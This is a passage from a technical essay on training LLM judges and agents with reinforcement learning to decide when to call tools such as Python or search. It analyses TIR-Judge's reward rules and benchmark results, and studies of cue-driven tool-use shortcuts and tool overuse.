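*Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) addresses the imbalance between tasks by estimating how often each task produces unanimous groups and drawing more prompts from the tasks that lose the most groups to the filter. To get equal numbers of surviving groups in the example above, the sampler would draw about 74% of its prompts from the task at 95% accuracy. This changes the balance of the updates, which the filter alone does not, because it changes the mixture of prompts before filtering. In a test with nine puzzle tasks,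 the full method raised accuracy on the worst task by 6 points over DAPO, though part of that improvement may come from another component that gives more weight to lagging tasks. All the tasks in the paper were checkable, and it leaves open how the method would work on tasks that are not.

### Dividing by the spread

Step 4 changes how much each group counts. If four of a group's eight rollouts are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so dividing by it doubles the numbers from step 3. If seven are correct, it is 0.33, so the division triples them. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this uneven weighting a difficulty bias and removes the division. *Part I* (2025) found that removing it made training more stable on easy data, where nearly all the rewards in a group are the same.

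The division changes the threshold modestly. With groups of eight, it multiplies the average update by about 2.8 on tasks where the judge is 95% accurate and by about 2.2 on tasks where it is 70% accurate. If the judge is 95% accurate on checkable tasks and 70% accurate on open ones, the threshold falls from 20% to about 17%. If the accuracies are reversed, it rises to about 24% instead.

### Calls that never happen

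Training can only compare rollouts that the judge writes. If q is zero, the update q(1 − q) × g is zero, however large the gain would be. Rad and colleagues describe the same barrier for correct answers, since this kind of training can make an existing behaviour more common but cannot create one that has no chance of occurring. The update is also zero when q is one, so a judge that always calls the tool cannot learn to do without it.

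A language model rarely gives any text a probability of exactly zero, but a very low probability has nearly the same effect. If the judge calls the tool in 1% of rollouts, only about 8% of groups of eight contain a call. If it calls the tool in 0.1% of rollouts, fewer than 1% of groups do. Under the simplified update used above, the call rate takes about eight times as long to rise from 1% to 50% as from 10% to 50%.

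GRPO also limits how far a single round of training can change a probability. *DAPO* gives the example of a word with a probability of 0.01, which can rise only to 0.012 under the usual 20% limit before the judge writes new rollouts. At that rate, reaching 0.5 takes at least 22 rounds. DAPO raises the limit to 28%, which reduces the minimum to 16 rounds.

An unskilled judge may also learn to avoid a tool that would have been useful later. If its first programs crash or count the wrong thing, the gain from calling the tool is negative at first, and training makes calls rarer. The judge then gets less practice and may almost stop calling the tool before its code is good enough to help. In a related failure, Yang and colleagues' model did not learn to use Python effectively on the mathematics problems, and its accuracy on them stayed at roughly 45% to 50% throughout 30 training steps.

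Xu and colleagues say that applying reinforcement learning directly often gives poor results because the starting model is not good enough at reasoning and using tools. One remedy is to first train the judge on examples of successful judgments that contain working code, so that useful calls are already common enough to reinforce.

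## TIR-Judge, a judge trained with code on both kinds of task

TIR-Judge is a family of four judges that can run Python while they score or compare responses. Xu and colleagues released it in October 2025 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. As far as they know, nobody had previously used reinforcement learning to train a judge's reasoning and tool use together. J1, which Whitehouse and colleagues also trained on both kinds of prompt, reasons only in text.

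Two of the judges start from Qwen3-8B and two from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, open models with 8 billion and 4 billion parameters. Each judge can make up to three tool calls per judgment. Each call runs a separate program, so variables don't carry over between calls. If a program crashes, the judge receives only the last line of the error message. The DAPO training uses groups of eight rollouts and leaves out the interpreter's outputs so that the judge doesn't learn to recite them.

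### The training mixture

The training set has 26,361 examples, each with a prompt, two or more responses and a label. They come from ten sources, which the table groups by domain.

| Domain | Pointwise | Pairwise | Listwise | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3,750 | 3,750 | 536 | 8,036 | 30.5% |
| Code | 3,000 | 3,000 | 472 | 6,472 | 24.6% |
| General reasoning | 1,700 | 1,700 | 190 | 3,590 | 13.6% |
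| Countable instructions | 1,500 | 1,500 | 263 | 3,263 | 12.4% |
| Helpfulness | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 4,000 | 15.2% |
| Safety | 500 | 500 | 0 | 1,000 | 3.8% |

Helpfulness and safety examples together make up 19% of the total, and none of them are listwise. The checkable share is between 56%, if all the code examples are "general coding", and 81%, if none are. Xu and colleagues count general coding as open but do not say how many of the code examples it includes.

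Sampling and testing answers produced the pairs for countable instructions and for most of the mathematics and general reasoning. Qwen3-8B wrote some of those answers, so the larger judges, which start from that model, learn partly by comparing its answers. In the listwise examples, every wrong response has a different final answer from the right one. The code and safety pairs come from existing collections. The helpfulness pairs come from HelpSteer3, from which Xu and colleagues kept only pairs where annotators clearly preferred one response, so the judge is not trained on close helpfulness pairs.

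### Getting the first useful programs

Xu and colleagues tried two ways to get the small model to write working code often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it. For TIR-Judge-Distill, they had a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, judge training examples with code execution switched on. They kept about 10,000 of its successful judgments, trained the small model to imitate them, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

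TIR-Judge-Zero has no teacher. Its training goes as follows:

1. Apply reinforcement learning directly to the starting model.
2. Have the resulting judge write four rollouts for each training prompt.
3. Keep only the rollouts with a correct verdict, the right format and no code errors. If several remain for a prompt, keep the one with the fewest tool calls, and break ties by choosing the shortest.
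4. Train the original starting model to imitate the rollouts that remain.
5. Apply reinforcement learning to this model, then return to step 2.

The published results cover two passes through steps 2 to 5. Imitating filtered rollouts without reinforcement learning brought only modest gains. At 8 billion parameters, Zero took 29 hours on eight H100 processors and cost about $690. Distill took 11 hours and cost about $340, including $130 for Gemini.

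Step 3 also affects how often the judge runs code. Suppose the judge calls the tool in 80% of its rollouts on some kind of prompt, and all these rollouts are correct and free of errors. A rollout with no call always has the fewest calls, so step 3 keeps a rollout with code only when all four contain code, which happens with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%. The next round of reinforcement learning then starts from a judge trained on rollouts that use code for 41% of these prompts instead of 80%.

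When only the rollouts with code are correct, step 3 always keeps one that uses code. But a pairwise judge that guesses is right half the time, so step 3 can choose a lucky guess made without code over a rollout that used code to count carefully. Xu and colleagues select first for the fewest tool calls to encourage efficient tool use. They credit this selection for TIR-Judge handling more prompts per second than the text-only judges they compared it with.

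### The reward and the no-tool rule

The reward has three parts, each equal to 1 or 0. R_c is 1 when the verdict matches the label. R_t is 1 when every program runs without an error and the judge stays within its three calls. R_f is 1 when the output has the required format. The total is

R = R_c × (0.1 + 0.9 × [R_f = 1 and R_t = 1]),

where the square bracket equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. A correct verdict therefore earns 1 when the conditions hold and 0.1 when they do not. A wrong verdict earns 0.

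R_f has one more condition for safety and general helpfulness prompts, where it is 1 only if the judge made no tool call. Xu and colleagues call this a heuristic to discourage unnecessary calls. Under this *no-tool rule*, a judge that runs code on such a prompt and reaches the right verdict receives a reward of 0.1.

Suppose that, for the two replies to the bereaved sister, the judge picks the labelled reply 65% of the time when it runs code and 70% when it only reads. If the reward depended only on the verdict, running code would lower the expected reward by 0.70 − 0.65 = 0.05. Under the no-tool rule, the expected reward with code is 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.065, so running code lowers it by 0.70 − 0.065 = 0.635, almost 13 times as much.

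The rule also applies when code would help. If running code raised accuracy from 60% to 95%, it would still change the expected reward by 0.095 − 0.60 = −0.505. Calling the tool could raise the expected reward only if it made the judge more than ten times as accurate, which is impossible for a pairwise judge that is right half the time by guessing. For example, if a helpfulness prompt asks for a condolence note of under 80 words, a judge that counts the words loses 90% of its reward, even if the count determines the correct answer.

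On checkable prompts the no-tool rule does not apply, but broken code still cuts the reward for a correct verdict by the same 90%. Suppose the judge is right 80% of the time with code and 60% without. Suppose also that a share k of its rollouts with code meet the format and tool conditions, whether or not the verdict is right. The expected reward with code is then 0.8 × (0.1 + 0.9k).

| Share of clean rollouts, k | Expected reward with code | Gain from the tool |
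|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.44 | −0.16 |
| 72% | 0.60 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.73 | +0.13 |
| 100% | 0.80 | +0.20 |

Calling the tool increases the judge's average reward only when at least about 72% of the rollouts with code are clean. Below that, training makes the judge run less code, even though running code leads to more correct verdicts.

The reported error rates are far below 28%. Before training, Qwen3-8B had a syntax error rate of 4.95% and a format error rate of 0.97%. The rates were 3.65% and 0.14% for Distill, and 1.20% and 0.17% for Zero. Xu and colleagues do not say whether these are shares of programs or of judgments. If they are shares of programs and every judgment contained three programs, about 83% of the untrained model's rollouts would still be free of errors, so errors would not have stopped it from learning to run code in this example.

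Errors matter more when code helps less. If code raises accuracy only from 60% to 62%, calling the tool is worthwhile only when more than 96% of rollouts are clean. If the error rates are shares of judgments, the untrained model is just below that threshold at 94%, and Zero is above it at nearly 99%. A judge could therefore avoid code on such prompts at first, then start using it once its code had improved on other prompts.

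The error categories are also puzzling. Xu and colleagues report no runtime errors for any of the three models, yet the failures they list in the conference version include references to undefined variables, which cause runtime errors in Python.

Code can also run without errors and check the wrong thing. Xu and colleagues describe a prompt that asks for light-hearted advice on learning about AI, in exactly 150 words, as a numbered list whose items each begin with a capital letter. The response has seven items, each opening with a bold heading. Zero's program looks for a number followed by a capital letter, but the asterisks that mark the bold text prevent a match. The program finds no items, and the judge gives the response the lowest score, 1. The response may have deserved a low score anyway, because the program counted 147 words. But the item count is wrong, and Xu and colleagues remark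 that counting the items by reading would have been simpler and more reliable. R_t is still 1 for this judgment because the code ran without errors.

Adding the three parts of the reward instead of multiplying them can give a wrong verdict some reward for tidy output. On PPE Correctness, a benchmark described below, this change lowered the pairwise accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter Zero from 76.3% to 71.6% and that of Distill from 71.3% to 65.6%.

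### How the rule changes the balance of the mixture

The no-tool rule partly makes up for the small number of open prompts. In the examples above, the gain from running code was +0.20 on checkable prompts with clean code and −0.05 on open ones. The rule covers 19% of the examples. Without it, if the judge can tell the two kinds of prompt apart, the pressure to run code on the other 81% would be proportional to 0.81 × 0.20 = 0.162. The pressure against running it on the 19% would be proportional to 0.19 × 0.05 = 0.0095, which is 17 times weaker, and training could easily end before the judge had learned not to run code there. The rule raises this second figure to 0.19 × 0.635 = 0.121, so the judge learns when to run code and when not to at a similar speed.

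A judge that cannot tell the two kinds of task apart learns to run code on both when the share of checkable tasks in its training mix is above a threshold. The rule raises that threshold from 20% to 76%. TIR-Judge's mix is 81% checkable, only slightly above the new threshold. With these made-up gains, a few thousand more helpfulness prompts would have taught such a judge not to run code on either kind of task.

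The rule has no effect on an open prompt when all of the judge's verdicts are correct, because the DAPO filter, as Xu and colleagues define it, discards such groups regardless of their rewards. Suppose all eight rollouts on a safety prompt reach the right verdict, four with code and four without. The four with code earn 0.1 and the other four earn 1, a large difference that would teach the judge to skip the code, but the filter discards the group. If the judge is right 89% of the time on every safety prompt, close to Qwen3-8B's starting accuracy on one benchmark, the filter discards about 39% of its safety groups for this reason.

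### The benchmarks

Xu and colleagues tested the judges on seven public benchmarks. PPE Correctness has five parts: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), MATH, GPQA (difficult science questions), MBPP-Plus (short programs) and IFEval (countable instructions). IFBench also tests instruction following, but a program cannot check many of its constraints. CodeJudgeBench covers code generation. RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench mix several domains, and the first two include chat and safety. RewardBench 2 is the only listwise test, where the judges pick the best of four responses.

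For the pairwise results, each pair appears once in a random order, and guessing scores 50%. In the pointwise format, a judge gets half credit when it gives both responses the same score, so always giving the same score would also get 50%.

The conference version adds results with the order of the responses reversed. The TIR-Judge models' scores change by at most 3.3 points, compared with nearly 9 for one untrained model. This is weak evidence about position bias because, if the order is random, a judge that always picks the first response scores about 50% both ways, so the comparison would not reveal its bias. J1's training on both orders addresses this bias more directly.

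These benchmarks provide much more evidence about checkable tasks than about open ones. Xu and colleagues report results only on the part of PPE labelled by correctness. PPE also has a part labelled by human preferences, which Whitehouse and colleagues used to test J1. Even the chat pairs in RM-Bench each have a right and a wrong response.

### Accuracy before and after training

The table gives pairwise accuracy for the models with 8 billion parameters. The second column shows Qwen3-8B with the same Python tool as TIR-Judge but without any training to use it.

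| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B with tool | Distill | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 65.5% | 65.7% | 73.0% | 75.7% |
| IFBench | 61.3% | 52.5% | 74.3% | 68.9% |
| CodeJudgeBench | 60.8% | 54.9% | 70.0% | 69.3% |
| RewardBench | 87.0% | 86.2% | 87.9% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 77.9% | 77.3% | 82.2% | 83.7% |
| JudgeBench | 67.5% | 65.9% | 72.6% | 72.0% |

Access to the tool lowered the untrained model's accuracy on five of the six benchmarks. In the pointwise format, it lowered accuracy on all six, including a fall from 61.1% to 56.7% on PPE Correctness. That fall comes entirely from IFEval, one of the benchmark's five parts, where accuracy dropped from 57.4% to 34.0%. Average accuracy on the other four parts rose slightly, with MATH rising from 64.2% to 72.4%.

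Code reduced accuracy most on instructions that can be checked by counting, where it should help most. On IFBench, pointwise accuracy fell from 55.9% to 27.1%, far below the 50% that a judge would get by giving every response the same score. The model must often have scored the worse response higher or failed to return a usable score, though its format error rate of under 1% makes the second explanation unlikely. Xu and colleagues conclude that the starting models are not good enough at writing code. A program with the same fault as the one that missed the bold headings would lead the judge to give a wrong score with confidence.

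Other untrained models gave mixed results. The smaller Qwen3 model improved with the tool on four of the six benchmarks in the pointwise format. Gemini-2.5-Flash, judging pairs, rose from 74.8% to 78.0% on PPE Correctness but fell from 93.4% to 90.1% on RewardBench. Xu and colleagues attribute its losses to tool overuse, since it sometimes makes so many calls that it reaches the limit before giving a verdict. All these comparisons measure the effect of having the tool available rather than the gain from using it, because a model with access decides for itself when to call the tool.

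After training, both 8-billion-parameter judges beat the untrained model on all six benchmarks. The PPE Correctness results show where most of the improvement lies. The last column shows results for RRM-32B, a judge with four times as many parameters that reasons only in text.

| Part of PPE Correctness | Qwen3-8B | TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 73.8% | 76.6% | 80.5% |
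| MATH | 80.2% | 94.0% | 94.3% |
| GPQA | 57.3% | 58.5% | 68.4% |
| MBPP-Plus | 57.8% | 68.8% | 72.8% |
| IFEval | 58.4% | 80.8% | 60.2% |
| Average | 65.5% | 75.7% | 75.3% |

Zero gained 22 points on countable instructions, 11 to 14 on mathematics and programming, and 1 to 3 on the two sets of multiple-choice questions, which depend more on knowledge. This is the pattern to expect if running code caused much of the improvement, but training on more examples from some domains than others could produce a similar one.

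Xu and colleagues emphasise that their small judge outperforms judges with 32 billion parameters on this benchmark. It does so only because of its results on IFEval, as RRM-32B is more accurate on the other four parts by 0.3 to 10 points. A large text-only judge is the better choice for science questions, while a small judge with code is much better for instructions that can be checked by counting.

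### Chat and safety

RM-Bench reports four domains separately, two of them open. The figures are again for pairs and 8 billion parameters.

| Domain | Qwen3-8B | TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 78.6% | 80.1% | +1.5 |
| Mathematics | 82.9% | 91.9% | +9.0 |
| Code | 61.6% | 69.0% | +7.4 |
| Safety | 88.6% | 93.9% | +5.3 |

Training on mostly checkable tasks did not make this judge worse at open tasks, at least by this measure. The reward penalised code on safety prompts, so the gain on safety probably comes from learning the labels, not from using the tool. The 1.5-point change on chat is too small to mean much, because the judge's overall RM-Bench score drops by 2.5 points when the responses swap places.

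The chat results were less favourable on RewardBench. On its deliberately hard chat pairs, accuracy fell from 79.0% to 77.4% with Zero and to 75.6% with Distill. Both 8-billion-parameter judges improved by about three points on its safety pairs. The smaller Zero judge fell from 80.1% to 78.2% on the same safety pairs, although it improved by ten points on RM-Bench's.

TIR-Judge shows little sign of the bias toward longer responses that Wang and colleagues found with HelpSteer3 labels. Xu and colleagues split the test pairs by whether the better response was longer or shorter, and accuracy differed by at most 2.3 points between the two groups. This may be because only 15% of the training examples come from HelpSteer3. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model had almost no gap either.

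In the listwise format, Zero 8B averaged 73.4% on RewardBench 2, 96% of the score of Claude Opus 4, then the leading model on that benchmark. It scored higher than Claude Opus 4 in mathematics (84.1% to 74.9%) but lower in safety (82.7% to 89.5%). The 4-billion-parameter Zero scored 62.9% on safety, the lowest in the comparison.

The lack of listwise safety examples in training may have contributed to these scores. Xu and colleagues give no listwise results for the untrained Qwen3 models, so it is unclear whether training raised or lowered the scores. The teacher seems to have helped the smaller model, since Distill 4B reached 73.1% on the same safety prompts. Xu and colleagues recommend distillation for adding abilities that the starting model lacks, including safety.

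### Training the same judge without the tool

In the comparisons so far, TIR-Judge has had both a tool and extra training. To separate their effects, Xu and colleagues trained a judge on the same data with code execution switched off. The judge with the tool was more accurate on all the reasoning and instruction benchmarks, but slightly worse on RM-Bench's chat and safety pairs. The paper shows these results as bars without printed numbers, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

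This is the best evidence that the tool itself improves judgments on checkable tasks, since both runs use the same examples and labels. The judge with the tool did slightly worse on chat and safety, which is harder to interpret. If it never ran code on those prompts, it would judge them in nearly the same way as the text-only judge. It may have run code on some of them, or used part of its limited training to learn to program. The difference may also be random.

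The chart in the conference version compares the two judges after the first stage of reinforcement learning (step 1 in the list above), before the selection of rollouts with the fewest calls. The finished judge may therefore run less needless code than the one in the chart. The finished judge has no matching text-only version.

### Training on one domain at a time

Xu and colleagues also trained four versions of Zero, one only on instructions, one only on coding, one only on reasoning, and one only on helpfulness and safety. They compared these with the judge trained on all the data, using the five parts of PPE Correctness and RM-Bench's chat and safety pairs. The chart of the results has no printed numbers either. They conclude that training only on chat or only on reasoning transfers poorly to other tasks, and that the full mixture generalises better. They attribute the poor transfer largely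 to a "scarcity of tool-use prompts", which keeps the judge from fully learning to use the tool.

One difficulty with this comparison is that the judges may have trained on different amounts of data. If each version used all the examples from its domain, the instruction judge trained on 3,263 examples, the helpfulness and safety judge on 5,000, the coding judge on 6,472 and the reasoning judge on 11,626. The full mixture has 26,361 examples, about two to eight times as many. Xu and colleagues do not say whether they kept the number of examples or training steps equal. A judge trained on 5,000 examples drawn from all the domains would show whether variety or quantity made the difference.

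The scarcity explanation is true almost by definition for the helpfulness and safety version. The no-tool rule applies to all its training prompts, so the judge can earn full reward only if it doesn't use code. If this judge does badly at counting letters, the result reflects the rule as much as the narrow mixture. Training the same version without the rule would separate the two effects.

A scarcity of tool-use prompts is a less convincing explanation for the reasoning version, because the no-tool rule covers none of its prompts and the judge may run code on all of them. "Tool-use prompts" could instead mean prompts on which code improves the verdict, but these do not seem scarce either. About 69% of the reasoning examples are mathematics, and on MATH the tool raised the untrained 8-billion-parameter model's pairwise accuracy from 80.2% to 85.2%. However, it lowered accuracy by one or two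 points on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which are more like the other 31%.

The reasoning judge may have practised writing the wrong kind of program. A program that checks a mathematical solution recomputes a number, but one that checks an instruction has to split text into words, find list items and handle formatting. The failure on bold headings shows how easily that goes wrong. A judge trained only on mathematics could therefore run code on nearly every IFEval prompt and still give poor verdicts. The call rate, which Xu and colleagues do not report, would distinguish the two explanations. It should be low on IFEval if the judge never learned to call the tool, and high if the judge calls it but writes the wrong programs.

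### Has the judge learned when to run code?

Xu and colleagues say the diverse mixture allows the model to learn "when tool invocation is beneficial and when pure reasoning suffices." The most direct evidence would be a high rate of tool calls on IFEval and a low rate on chat, but their text and tables don't report call rates by domain. Speed is at best an indirect measure of tool use, because it also depends on how much text the judge writes.

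If the finished judge runs code often on checkable prompts and rarely on open ones, the mixture is only one possible reason. The no-tool rule directly rewards the judge for not using the tool on helpfulness and safety prompts. The imitation data encourages the same behavior, because it consists only of rollouts that earned the full reward of 1. A rollout with code cannot earn that on helpfulness and safety prompts, so none of the examples the judge imitates there contain code. Isolating the mixture's effect would require training on the same data without the rule and comparing the call rates, but Xu and colleagues report no such run.

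The claim is more plausible for the remaining 81% of the examples, where no rule dictates whether the judge should call a tool. Any difference in call rate between, say, arithmetic and general knowledge would therefore come from the verdicts, the penalty for errors and the preference for fewer calls. The judge that miscounted the list items shows that this learning is incomplete.

The prompt that offers the judge Python lists what Python is good for, including capitalisation, word counts, calculation steps and test cases. The judge could therefore decide when to use Python by following that list, without having learned anything about its own accuracy. The appendix also contains a second set of prompts that does not mention Python. With these, the judge has to reason in text before its verdict and assess whether the response follows the instruction "while being harmless", a phrase missing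 from the prompts with tools.

The mention of harm suggests that Xu and colleagues wrote the second set for safety prompts, and perhaps for helpfulness prompts too. They could also have used it for the text-only judge. They do not say which prompts they used for which examples, in training or in testing. If safety examples always came with the prompt that leaves out Python, the researchers, rather than the judge, decided whether safety questions needed code when they chose the prompt. Anyone using the judge on a new request would then have to make the same choice first.

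## Whether the model learns when a tool is needed or only what the prompt looks like

A judge can learn to run code when a prompt looks like mathematics, rather than when the task needs computation. If code usually helps with mathematics and rarely with conversation, the first rule earns almost as much reward as the second.

Suppose a training set has 500 prompts that look like mathematics and 500 that look like chat. Running code helps on 450 of the mathematical prompts and 25 of the chat prompts. As in the earlier made-up example, it raises accuracy by 20 points where it helps and lowers it by 5 where it does not. A judge that runs code exactly where it helps is 9.5 points more accurate on average than one that never runs code. A judge that runs code on every prompt that looks like mathematics, and on no others, gains 8.75 points. The two judges act differently on only 75 of the 1,000 prompts,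 so training can favor the better rule only on those.

On TIR-Judge's helpfulness and safety prompts, the overlap is complete, because under the no-tool rule the domain alone determines whether the judge loses reward for using code.

### A test that keeps the question fixed

A *shortcut* is a learned response to a surface feature that accompanied the right behaviour in training but is not the reason for it. Yang and colleagues define a shortcut in tool choice as a case where the feature makes the model much more likely to call a tool, but the tool gives no advantage on the question itself.

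Their test uses pairs of prompts that contain the same question, but only one prompt in each pair contains the surface feature, which they call a *cue*. They measure the shortcut's strength on questions that don't need the tool, by subtracting the call rate without the cue from the call rate with it. A model with no shortcut scores about zero.

Accuracy alone can hide the problem, since a model can search the web, ignore the results and still give the right answer.

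### Search calls on mathematics problems

Yang and colleagues deliberately created shortcuts by attaching a cue to either the 500 factual questions or the 500 mathematics problems in their training set and leaving the other half unchanged. They did a separate training run for each cue.

Three cues suggested search: a line imitating the label of a web index, the tag "[REFERENCE]", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags, as is common in systems that retrieve documents. Three others suggested code: the header of a notebook cell, the opening line of a Python script, and the tag "[CODE]".

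The table shows how often the models searched the web on mathematics problems after training with a search cue on the factual half. The training problems come from DeepMath, and GSM8K is a set of school word problems that the models did not train on.

| Cue | DeepMath, cue present | DeepMath, cue absent | GSM8K, cue present | GSM8K, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index label | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
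| Reference tag | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |
| Answer tags | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |

The largest rise in search rate was 39.2 points, for the web index label on GSM8K. When Yang and colleagues trained a model without any cue and then added one at test time, its search rate rose by at most 1.8 points.

The models did not need the cue to tell the two kinds of question apart. On ordinary mathematics problems they searched less than 3% of the time, so testing only those would have suggested that they knew when to search. Accuracy would not have revealed the shortcut either. On GSM8K problems, the model searched 40% of the time with the web index label and 1% without it, but its accuracy was similar, at 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without.

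Code cues on the mathematics half had little effect. The cue with the largest effect, the opening line of a script, raised Python calls on factual questions by 5.2 points, but it already raised them by 3.4 points in the untrained model.

### Why only search?

Yang and colleagues think a shortcut forms only for a tool that the model has learned to use well. Their model had learned to search effectively but not to use Python effectively. Training therefore reinforced searching on prompts that contained a cue. Python calls brought little extra success, so there was little for training to reinforce.

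The code cues might also have been weaker. To check this, Yang and colleagues swapped the cues, putting code cues on the factual questions and search cues on the mathematics problems. The first change raised searches on mathematics by at most 3.5 points, and the second raised Python calls on factual questions by at most 2.2 points. A strong shortcut therefore appeared only when the model had learned the tool and the cue suggested that tool.

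The evidence for the first condition is thin because the model learned to use search but did not learn to use Python well in any run. The results therefore can't show whether the condition applies to any learned tool or only to search. Training on problems where Python clearly raises accuracy would provide the missing comparison. TIR-Judge's training is closer to that case, since its judges became much better at using code. If Yang and colleagues are right, those judges are more prone to shortcuts than the models they started from.

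For a model to learn a shortcut, the cue must also be reliable during training. Yang and colleagues tested this for the answer tags by varying the share of cued examples that were factual questions. Searches on DeepMath rose by 21.7 points when that share was 100%, 12.1 at 90%, 11.7 at 80% and zero at 70%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the sharp drop between 80% and 70% may not be a general threshold. In the example with 1,000 prompts, code helps on 90% of the prompts that look like mathematics, which is within the range where shortcuts formed in this experiment.

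### Paying the model to skip needless calls

The shortcut disappeared when Yang and colleagues added a second reward. After each tool call, a small language model, GPT-5 Nano, used the question, the tool's name and the tool's input to classify whether a competent model could have answered correctly without the tool. Each needless call subtracted 0.5 from the total reward, while a correct final answer still added 1. A correct answer therefore earned 0.5 with one needless search and 0 with two.

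With this *necessity reward*, the cues changed the search rate on mathematics by at most 0.2 points on DeepMath and 0.3 on GSM8K. Accuracy was mostly similar to that of the models trained without a cue, from about 4 points lower to 6 points higher. But the published results with this reward cover only mathematics, where a model that never searched would also score perfectly on the shortcut test. Results on factual questions would show whether the model still searched when it needed to.

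All of these experiments are small. The model has 7 billion parameters and trained for 30 steps of 64 prompts, about two passes through the data, with one run per condition. It also solved problems rather than judging answers. The rises of 20 to 40 points are probably too large to be chance, but differences of two or three points between runs mean little.

### One verb, and the instructions around it

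Wording can also change whether a model calls a tool in a model not trained on artificial cues. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B, the starting model for the larger TIR-Judge models. They kept the programming task and the available tool the same and changed only the verb in the request. The model called the tool when the verb was "write" and answered in text when it was "discuss". They collected 500 such pairs for each of seven models.

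Only pairs in which the decision flipped were kept, so they show that changing one word can be enough to flip the decision, but not how often it does. Some of this sensitivity is reasonable, because a user who asks to discuss a function may not want anyone to run it. That makes the verb better evidence of whether a tool is needed than a web index label.

The instructions around the request also had a large effect. For requests with neutral wording, the average probability of starting with a tool call was 85%. Gong and colleagues then removed parts of the instructions. Without the template that shows how to write a tool call, the model almost stopped making tool calls. With only the template, the probability of starting with one was close to 100%, even for requests with verbs like "discuss", which had lowered it to 0.4% under the full instructions. The tool description made the model more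 sensitive to the wording of the request.

Both prompts in a test pair therefore need the same instructions, because a difference in instructions could by itself change how often the judge calls a tool.

### Tool calls on problems the model can already solve

Yang and colleagues tested for calls to the wrong tool. A more common problem is *tool overuse*, where the tool suits the domain but the model would have done as well without it. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, measured it in 16 models that could call Python while solving mathematics problems. Each model first tried every problem eight times without Python, and a problem counted as simple for that model if at least four attempts were correct. Averaged over three groups of models, the models called Python 0.93 times per simple GSM8K problem and 1.03 times per harder one.

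Python also lowered accuracy on the simple problems, by an average of 3 to 14 points depending on the group. Part of this drop may come from how the problems were sorted. If the eight attempts used to classify a problem as "simple" also served as the baseline, some problems got into the group by luck, and a second set of attempts would probably have scored lower even without Python. A model that solves a problem five times out of eight could also still benefit from a tool, so some of the 0.93 calls may have been justified.

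Zeng and colleagues measured how often models could solve each problem without tools by having them try it 1,024 times. When tools were available, Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it had solved more than 90% of the time, but often made none on problems it had solved less than 20% of the time. The researchers conclude that models misjudge what they know.

A domain shortcut could partly explain this. Every test problem was mathematics, so a model that calls Python whenever it sees mathematics would call it about equally often on easy and hard problems. The shortcut would not explain why Qwen3-8B sometimes made no calls on its hardest problems. Zeng and colleagues did not use paired prompts, which could have separated the two explanations.

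*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found a closer link between needing a tool and calling one in the same model. It counts a tool as necessary for a given model and question if the model fails at least once in ten attempts without it. On 4,000 arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B called a calculator on 76% of the problems where it needed one and 45% of those where it did not. If the model had gone only by the domain, these rates would have been equal. It may have been responding to the length of the expression, a surface feature that is also a fair guide to difficulty in arithmetic. Factual questions give fewer surface clues to difficulty, and on those the model called a search tool 32% of the time when it needed one and 18% when it did not.

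### When every call is free

Zeng and colleagues also blame rewards based only on the final answer, which do not penalise calls and so favour calling a tool for even a tiny gain in accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5 models with such a reward and tracked their calls on problems from the AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. The 7-billion-parameter model's average rose from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per problem.

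Many of the extra calls may have been useful, though. That model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 10% before training to 40% after. The 32-billion-parameter model made fewer calls on the easier GSM8K problems after the same kind of training, 0.5 per problem instead of 1.0. So rewarding only the final answer does not always increase calls.

Next they subtracted 0.05 from the reward for a correct answer for each call the model made. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and the model solves a problem 90% of the time without Python, a single call now increases the expected reward only if it raises that rate above about 92.3%. After training with this penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model made 86% fewer calls on GSM8K than with the original reward, with no loss of accuracy. On the 2024 AIME it made 49% fewer calls and its accuracy fell from 40% to 36%, a small difference on 30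 problems. On the 2025 AIME it made 71% fewer calls at about the same accuracy. The small penalty reduced calls by the largest percentage on the easiest problems, so it made the calls depend more on need.

Zeng and colleagues also tried training on preferences between attempts at the same problem, favouring correct attempts with few calls over attempts with many. After this training, Qwen3-8B made 23% fewer calls, and a 32-billion-parameter model already trained to use Python made 83% fewer. Both models became slightly more accurate.

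### Giving the model tools to reject

A model can also learn a shortcut from the list of tools it receives. If every listed tool is useful during training, using whatever is listed works as well as choosing carefully. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, trained models on multi-step tasks and added unneeded tools to each task's list. They drew these tools from three groups, based on whether their written descriptions had high, medium or low similarity to those of the needed tools.

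They then repeated the reinforcement learning with two other kinds of tool list. Models given only the needed tools did worst. Adding five to nine random tools from other domains helped, but the mixture of similar and dissimilar tools worked best. Tian and colleagues explain that a model never learns to reject a plausible but wrong tool if it never sees one. Training also has to reward the model for rejecting such tools. Their reward was 1 for solving three subtasks with three calls, and 0.67 if the model needed six.

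These tasks taught the models which tool to call more than whether to call one. Tian and colleagues removed tasks in which an intermediate step needed no tool, so a model could rarely do well by making no calls. A judge with only a Python interpreter has to decide whether to use it. The equivalent training tasks for that judge would be prompts where code looks useful but isn't, and prompts where code looks useless but would settle the verdict.

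### Two prompts that would mislead a judge

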